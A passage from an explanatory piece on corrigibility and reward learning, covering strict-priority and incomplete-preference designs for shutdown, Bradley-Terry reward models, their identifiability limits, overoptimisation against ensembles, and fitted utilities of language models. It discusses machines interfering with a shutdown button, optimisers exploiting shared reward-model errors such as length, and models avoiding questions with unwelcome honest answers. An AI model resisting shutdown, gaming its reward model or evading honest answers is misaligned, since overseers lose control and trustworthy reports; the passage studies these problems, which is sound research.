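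They therefore use a *lexicographic* utility, which ranks options on one measure and uses a second only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by first letter and then by second. The first measure is whether the machine follows the shutdown instruction, and the second is how well it does its task. The machine scores equally well on the first measure whether it shuts down when told to or stays on when told to, so it has no reason to shut itself down unasked.

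Strict priorities give up the *Archimedean* property, under which enough of a small good can outweigh a larger one. They are awkward under uncertainty, because even a tiny chance of violating the top priority outweighs everything below it. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a machine with a strict rule against killing might refuse to drive to fetch a coffee. They think shutdown is a better candidate for strict priority because the instruction is clear, provided that something can take over safely, as a pilot does when the autopilot is switched off. In their model, the person gives the instruction before the machine acts, so the model doesn't cover a machine that acts earlier to influence that instruction.

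*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) proposes a longer list of priorities. In order, the machine should wait for approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do its task. Nayebi limits how much the task can be worth, so ordinary weights are enough to enforce the order. Acting without approval lowers the first score from 1 to −1, a loss weighted too heavily for the other scores to make up.

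Nayebi proves that such a machine always waits for approval in the partially observable game, whatever each side knows. In the file example, always waiting lowers the payoff by 0.75 if the machine can't send messages. Nayebi's version allows truthful messages, so the machine could tell the person which type of code it has written, and always waiting would be worth 2. If the machine learns its priorities imperfectly, the chance that it violates them has an upper bound that grows in proportion to the error.

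A machine that always defers isn't necessarily beneficial, because the person may approve harmful actions. Nayebi shows that the average result is no worse than 0 if shutdown does no harm on average and the person always refuses actions she expects to be worse than shutdown. She can still be wrong in individual cases. If Alice answers wrongly 10% of the time in the −10 to 90 version, always deferring to her yields an average of 36.4, compared with 40 for booking outright. Strict priority means accepting this loss in return for not having to trust Rob's prior. Carey raises the related concern that if a machine defers whenever it could be shut down, there is much less point in giving it any autonomy.

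### Leaving shutdown unranked

Elliott Thornley has proved that a machine that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, that one that prefers the button pressed will try to get it pressed, and that a machine discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. These theorems assume a standard decision-theoretic framework. Thornley proposes giving the machine incomplete preferences instead. It would have preferences between outcomes in which it shuts down at the same time, but none between outcomes in which it shuts down at different times.

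An agent may choose either of two unranked options, so the proposal needs another rule. The agent must reject a plan if another plan is at least as good for every possible shutdown time and better for at least one.

Suppose a machine gets 5 if it shuts down early and 10 if it shuts down late, and thinks the two equally likely. For a cost of 1, it can interfere with the button and reduce the chance of early shutdown to 10%:

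| Plan | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Interfere with it | 4 | 9 | 8.5 |

An expected-value agent would interfere, but Thornley's machine wouldn't, because interfering is worse by 1 whenever it shuts down. If interfering added 1 instead of subtracting it, the results would be 6 and 11, and the machine would interfere. The proposal therefore relies on resistance to shutdown always involving some loss, a condition that failed in Carey's example. The machine also wouldn't accept any loss to prevent an accidental shutdown, even one its users would very much want it to avoid.

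## When the candidate utility functions are learned from data

An agent that serves someone else usually has to build its candidate utility functions from evidence about that person. The easiest evidence to collect is a choice between two options. Chatbot developers collect many such choices by showing people two answers to the same question and asking which is better. They use these choices to train a *reward model*, a neural network that scores answers, to predict which answer people will pick. They then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. The reward model is a learned candidate utility function, so a developer who trains several has a set of candidates much like the donor's.

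### How choices become scores

Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. As Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, sets it out, the probability that a person picks answer *x* over answer *y* depends on their scores *r*(*x*) and *r*(*y*):

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)))

Training looks for the scores that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives the quantity to minimise, which is the sum, over all choices, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the person picked. With a single pair of answers we can solve this by hand. If a share *p* of people pick *x*, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

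| Share who pick *x* | Gap between the scores |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

The method therefore infers how strong people's preferences are from how consistently they choose, without asking them directly. This inference can be wrong. Suppose two people prefer clinics to reserves equally strongly, but one picks clinics 95% of the time and the other, who is tired, only 70%. Models fitted separately to each person would give utility gaps of 2.94 and 0.85, so averaging the models would give the alert person about three and a half times as much influence.

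*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the more general version of the formula, called Boltzmann rationality. It multiplies the utilities by a number β, which is 0 for someone who chooses at random and very large for someone who almost always picks the best option. Choices reveal only the product of β and the utilities, much as choices among menus revealed only the product of a taste's probability and its scale.

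The formula also doesn't fix the zero point. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the gaps between scores, so it doesn't change the predictions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore warns that a single score can't be interpreted as a probability. Ford showed in 1957 when the data determine the scores in classic uses of the formula, such as ranking players in a tournament. But *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that this theory doesn't carry over directly to a network that has to score every pair of question and answer. If people only compare answers to the same question, you can add a different constant to the scores for each question and fit the data equally well.

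The levels of two separately fitted models are therefore not comparable without a convention. A developer could set the score of some reference answer to 0 in every model, but the worst-case rule's choice may then depend on the reference. For example, if two models score answer A at 4 and 1 and answer B at 2 and 2, relative to a refusal, the rule picks B. If the reference is instead a stock apology, which the models score at 3 and −1 relative to the refusal, A scores 1 and 2, B scores −1 and 3, and the rule picks A. Expected value and minimax regret would each make the same choice with either reference, but they still need comparable units, which here depend on how noisy each person's choices were.

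### What unlimited data would leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, asked how much of a utility function would remain unknown however much data the learner had. They study an agent that moves from state to state and collects a reward at each step. The learner sees either a person's comparisons between sequences of steps or a demonstration of how the person would act. Leaving aside steps that can never happen, their main results are:

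| Data | What stays unknown |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of partial sequences that follow the Boltzmann formula with a known β | nothing |
| Error-free comparisons of partial sequences | at least the unit; in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |
| Choices between lotteries over full sequences | the zero and unit of a sequence's total reward, and how that total divides among some steps |
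| Noisy demonstrations | changes that cancel out along the way, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible results |
| Perfect demonstrations | anything that leaves the best actions the same |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones. If someone always picks reserves over the mixed programme, and the mixed programme over clinics, the learner can't tell whether the mixed programme is nearly as good as reserves or nearly as bad as clinics. If she picks reserves 60% of the time in the first comparison and the mixed programme 95% of the time in the second, the formula gives utility gaps of 0.41 and 2.94. Her mistakes therefore provide cardinal as well as ordinal information. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the exact form of the noise, and many other kinds of error wouldn't have this effect.

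If all the remaining utility functions recommend the same action, the learner can use any of them. Error-free comparisons of outcomes don't guarantee this when actions have uncertain results, because they only rank the outcomes, and choosing between gambles also depends on how much better one outcome is than another.

Demonstrations in one environment may not show a machine what an action is worth in another. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal chance, and demonstrations show that it is worth 5 on average. The states could be worth 10 and 0, 5 and 5, or 0 and 10. If the action always leads to the first state in the new environment, it could be worth 10, 5 or 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward can take any value wherever the two environments behave differently. The later paper *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*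 (2024) gives exact characterisations for the three most common models of demonstrator behaviour, and none of them removes this ambiguity.

### When mistakes don't follow the formula

The most favourable row of the table assumes that people make mistakes only because two options are close in value. Xing argues that a comparison can also be hard because the difference is hidden. If one answer contains a subtle but serious error, hurried readers may split evenly between it and a correct answer. The Bradley–Terry formula would then assign both answers the same value.

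In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice equal the true difference in value, multiplied by how much attention people pay to that comparison, plus a default tendency such as a liking for familiar formats. Even without any default tendency, uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose that answers A, B and C are truly worth 2, 1 and 0, and that people choose as follows:

| Comparison | Share who pick the better answer |
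|---|---|
| A against B | 60% |
| A against C | 60% |
| B against C | 88% |

The majority prefers the better option in every pair, but the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks B first. B scores higher than A because B's advantage over C was easy to see, while A's larger advantage over C went mostly unnoticed.

We can detect this failure because under Bradley–Terry the log-odds must sum to zero around any cycle. Here the log-odds for A over B and B over C add up to 2.4, but those for A over C are only 0.4. Xing tested for such inconsistencies in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. After leaving out ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with the 2.5% that chance alone would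 produce on average (*p* = 0.008). The excess is statistically significant but small, so one score per model captures nearly all the variation in the log-odds. Xing acknowledges that the excess needn't come from inattention, because pooling people with different tastes can also produce cycles.

Some errors leave no such trace. If readers consistently favour concise answers, the reward model can add a bonus for concision to each score and fit the choices perfectly. No number of further comparisons would separate the bonus from what readers would value on reflection. Xing proves that, if attention and default tendencies can vary freely, any utility function is consistent with any set of choices. Tan and colleagues cite a related result by Armstrong and Mindermann. Even a learner that favours simple explanations may be unable to rule out that people are trying to satisfy their preferences as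 little as possible but are bad at it.

### Forced choices between incomparable options

A person may also choose inconsistently because she has no settled way to trade one value against another. A learner that assumes a single utility function will mistake this inconsistency for random error. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by Benavoli and colleagues, models her as averaging two utility functions with a weight that varies slightly between choices, and in this model the apparent errors grow with the size of the trade-off.

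The donor's grants show how misleading this can be. Suppose the weight on nature averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and health gets the rest. At the average weight, reserves and the mixed programme are each worth 6 and clinics are worth 4. Both options beat clinics by 2 points, yet the donor would pick reserves over clinics 84% of the time and the mixed programme over clinics 98% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model would put the gaps at 1.7 and 3.8. The donor would reverse the first preference more often because swapping reserves for clinics gives up all of one value for all of the other.

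The same donor would choose reserves and the mixed programme equally often, so the learner would treat them as equally good. But they may instead be incomparable. The standard test is to improve one option slightly. If reserves scored 10.5 for nature instead of 10, someone who had found the two equally good would now always pick reserves. The donor would pick them only 61% of the time, because the change is small compared with the variation in the weight. But the learner would record this as a slight preference.

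Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, illustrates the general point with a traveller who picks Lisbon over Barcelona. The traveller may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have formed a preference by thinking further, and an observer can't tell which from the choice alone. Wang suggests giving a machine several reward models that weigh its objectives slightly differently, and treating a choice as hard when they disagree. This is the unanimity rule applied to learned candidates. With weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on nature, reserves score 5, 6 and 7 against 6 for the mixed programme, so the choice is hard, and it remains hard after the small improvement. Clinics score lower than the mixed programme under all three weights, so that choice isn't hard.

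The proposal is conceptual, and Wang reports no test of it. Its results would depend heavily on where the models come from. If a developer trains copies of one model on the same choices with different random starting points, the copies may disagree because there is too little data rather than because several weightings are acceptable. More data would remove the first kind of disagreement but should leave the second.

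A simpler remedy is to let people pick more than one option. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, did this with 138 people and 50 menus of gift cards. Anyone who selected a whole menu received a random item from it, so people had a reason to do this only if they didn't mind which one they got. They selected both items on 16% of the two-item menus. The choices of 100 people came reasonably close to maximising a utility function, and 83% of these people were indifferent between at least two items, which forced single choices would have hidden. However, the experiment doesn't separate indifference from incomparability. Benavoli and colleagues show that a learning algorithm can use choices of more than one option. From 100 simulated choices in which the person could keep several options, their method recovered two utility functions, up to changes that don't affect the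 choices.

### Why long menus look better than they are

Learned scores contain errors, and an agent that picks the highest score tends to pick an option whose score is too high. Suppose that all the options on a menu are equally good, and that each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The errors average zero, but the largest of them doesn't:

| Options on the menu | Average excess of the best score over the truth |
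|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |

An agent that values a menu by its best score will therefore give up value for options that add nothing. Suppose it must choose between one well-studied grant, which it knows is worth 6, and a menu of ten untested grants, each actually worth 5, with σ = 1. The best of the ten will score about 6.5 on average, so the agent will usually choose the menu and end up with a grant worth 5.

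Flexibility that has real value produces the same figures. If the ten grants truly differ in value with a standard deviation of σ, and the donor will learn their values before choosing, the menu is worth 1.54σ more than a single grant. So a wide spread of scores is a reason to keep options open only if the agent expects to find out which scores are right. Otherwise, the spread is only a reason to distrust the highest score.

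The usual correction is to pull each score towards the average, by an amount that depends on how much of the spread in scores comes from error. If the true values and the errors both have standard deviation σ, the agent should halve each score's distance from the average. This lowers the best of ten scores from 2.18σ above average to 1.09σ, which is what the agent can expect to get. But the agent has to know how large the errors are, and it may not be able to learn this from comparisons alone.

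Training a chatbot against a reward model is like picking the highest-scoring answer from a very large set. If a million answers were equally good, the top score would exceed the true value by about 4.9 standard deviations of the error, even if the errors were independent and normal. Real errors are often systematic, and an optimiser can find the same one repeatedly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives length as an example, since longer answers tend to get higher scores.

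### Decision rules on a set of learned models

A developer can train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and combine their scores with any of the rules for candidate utility functions. Suppose there are ten equally good options and ten models on a common scale. The table shows how far the chosen option's combined score exceeds its true value, first if every model makes its own errors and then if all ten make the same ones:

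| Rule | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Use one model | 1.54σ | 1.54σ |
| Average the models | 0.49σ | 1.54σ |
| Best case | 2.51σ | 1.54σ |
| Worst case | −0.70σ | 1.54σ |

The best-case rule favours overestimates, because it picks the highest of a hundred scores. Averaging cancels most of the independent errors. The worst-case rule overcorrects, so an agent that uses it may reject a good menu of uncertain options in favour of a mediocre one it is sure about. None of these rules helps with errors that the candidate functions share.

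Models trained on the same people's choices probably fall in between. If half of the error variance is shared, averaging ten models lowers the overestimate only from 1.54σ to 1.14σ, and adding more models can't bring it below 1.09σ.

The next example has three models and three answers. The padded answer fools only the first model, but the long answer fools all three:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | True value |
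|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Padded | 9 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Long | 8 | 7 | 8 | 2 |

If only the plain and padded answers are available, the average, the worst-case rule and minimax regret all pick the plain one, and the best-case rule picks the padded one. When the long answer is added, the first three rules all switch to it, although it is the worst of the three answers. Even unanimity ranks the long answer above the plain one, because every model scores it higher.

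Pessimism therefore protects the agent only where the models disagree. An agent that asks a person for help whenever its models disagree would ask about the padded answer but not the long one. To catch the second mistake, the developer needs models that err in different ways, rather than more copies of the same model. The developer could, for instance, train models on choices by more careful readers or by readers who saw different information.

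### When the right candidate is missing

The guarantees of all these rules cover only the candidate utility functions. The largest regret, for example, is calculated only over the candidates, so the true loss can be greater if the right utility function isn't among them. A learner may not notice that it is missing, because it will settle on whichever candidate best predicts the observed choices.

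More data can then make the agent more confident in the wrong answer. Of the three answers that people compared with uneven attention, A is better than B. But if the votes match the stated percentages exactly, a learner that trusts the Bradley–Terry formula and starts with no opinion would be about 76% confident that B is better than A after 100 comparisons of each pair, and about 99% confident after 1,000. An agent that asks for help only when it is unsure would ask less and less often as it saw more comparisons.

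Such an agent should also check whether any of its candidates fits the data. In this example, 1,000 comparisons of each pair would show clearly that the gaps don't cancel, and the agent could treat that as a reason to defer even though its best candidate has no serious rival. The check wouldn't reveal a consistent liking for concise answers, because that fits the formula perfectly.

Adding more candidates only partly solves the problem. If a learner allows for every possible pattern of attention and bias, its candidates will include the true one, but by Xing's result it can never narrow them down using choices alone. Shortening the list lets the learner reach a conclusion, which may be wrong. Designers therefore have to rule out some explanations of human error on other grounds, such as psychological research. Tan and colleagues recommend models that account for people's limited time and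 mental resources, since many mistakes follow predictably from these limits.

### Is the learned uncertainty good enough for deciding when to defer?

An agent's uncertainty is *calibrated* if the things it considers 90% likely turn out to be true about 90% of the time. Deciding whether to defer can require very good calibration. In one version of the hotel example, Rob should stop asking Alice if she gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2% of the time, so slightly misjudging her reliability would reverse the decision.

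Reward models don't provide probabilities by themselves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* says that using their scores to decide when to pass a case on, or when to block an answer for safety, requires a separate step that converts the scores into probabilities. A developer can build such a step for mathematics or programming by checking which answers were correct. For questions of value, the only check is often more human choices, which may contain the same errors.

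Even a large number of choices can carry little information. Xing calculates how many are needed to tell which of two answers is better. If the true difference shifts the log-odds by only 0.1, keeping the chance of error to at most 5% takes at least 324 choices. If people are half as attentive, the minimum is 1,296. The learner usually doesn't know how attentive people were, so it can't tell which minimum applies.

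Recording how long people take might also help, as Xing suggests, since a quick even split and a slow one may mean different things. But response times need careful interpretation. In Gerasimou's data, people took 5.8 seconds on average when they selected one of two items and 7.6 seconds when they selected both, which could mean that selecting both was a harder decision or just that it took an extra click.

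In simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, only the machines that represented their uncertainty ever deferred. But the simulated people had utility functions of the kind the machines assumed, and their errors followed the assumed formula. The simulations therefore don't settle the harder question of whether representing uncertainty is still useful when those assumptions are wrong. For now, a designer has more reason to trust an agent's decision to defer than its decision not to.

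### Utility functions fitted to language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) also used these methods to study the preferences of language models. They gave 23 models forced choices between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each question with the options in both orders, combined the answers, and fitted a relative of the Bradley–Terry formula in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average.

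Larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in 25% of triples. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

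A lack of cycles in a model's preferences supports only an ordinal reading of its utilities, but Mazeika and colleagues' tests with lotteries give evidence for a cardinal one. Their fitting method infers the distance between outcomes from how consistently a model chooses between them. For an expected-utility agent, those distances also determine which gambles it accepts. The tests found that the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes in larger models. The two ways of measuring strength of preference therefore agreed more as models grew, which would be surprising if the distances were meaningless.

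Their most widely noticed result was that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Such an exchange rate depends less on cardinal utility than it may seem to, because it only shows which quantities rank equally. But it relies on the smooth curve the researchers fitted to each kind of life, and on the ranking staying the same when the question changes.

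*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested that kind of stability with choices between films. In four large models, rankings from similarly worded questions correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. When the researchers asked which film to recommend to a general audience, the correlation with the other rankings fell to between 0.26 and 0.31. The models' preferences could still be coherent, because that is a different question. But a utility function fitted to a model's answers to one kind of question may not guide the model elsewhere.

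Stated preferences may also differ from what a model does. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model made 900 choices between questions to answer. Nearly all the models preferred questions that invited the sort of writing they produce when free to write anything, and avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models again had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the chance of a cycle.

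Part of this trend may come from *position bias*, a tendency to choose an option because it is listed first or because it is listed second. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with a strong position bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for the questions and to −0.25 for a set of professional tasks. The latter is indistinguishable from chance with 13 models. They think the full results are more representative, because a model that chooses by position is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for predicting behaviour, but the weaker figures are more relevant to whether more capable models have better-ordered *values*, because a model can lose its position bias without its values becoming better ordered.

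Other studies from 2026 are also less favourable. Wang and colleagues report that Yamin and colleagues measured language models' revealed preferences, contrasted them with stated ones, and found only moderate coherence. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether language models would work harder for outcomes with high fitted utilities and, according to Wang and colleagues, found no reliable effect. People usually make an effort to get what they strongly want, so this result counts against treating the size of a model's fitted utilities as a measure of how much it wants things, although their order may still be informative.

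Even the size of the gaps depends partly on a technical setting. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that when a language model answers with a single token (a word or part of a word), its choices follow exactly the kind of formula economists use for noisy choosers. The model's internal scores for the possible answers can therefore serve as utilities. The paper describes training an open model to have a known attitude to risk and accurately recovering that attitude from choices the model hadn't seen in training, so the method works when there is a stable utility function to find. But it also reports that some models' choices depended on the order of the options and on which other options were available, and utilities in the ordinary sense shouldn't depend on either.

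Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Halving it doubles the log-odds of a single-token choice, which doubles every fitted utility gap without changing the order. At a temperature of 0, the eight models in the film study gave the same answer to a repeated question at least 95.9% of the time on average, which leaves very little noise for inferring strength of preference. For a capable model and a fixed wording, the evidence therefore supports an ordinal reading of the fitted utilities fairly well. A cardinal reading needs separate evidence from lotteries, and comparing the gaps fitted to two different models also requires a justified common unit.
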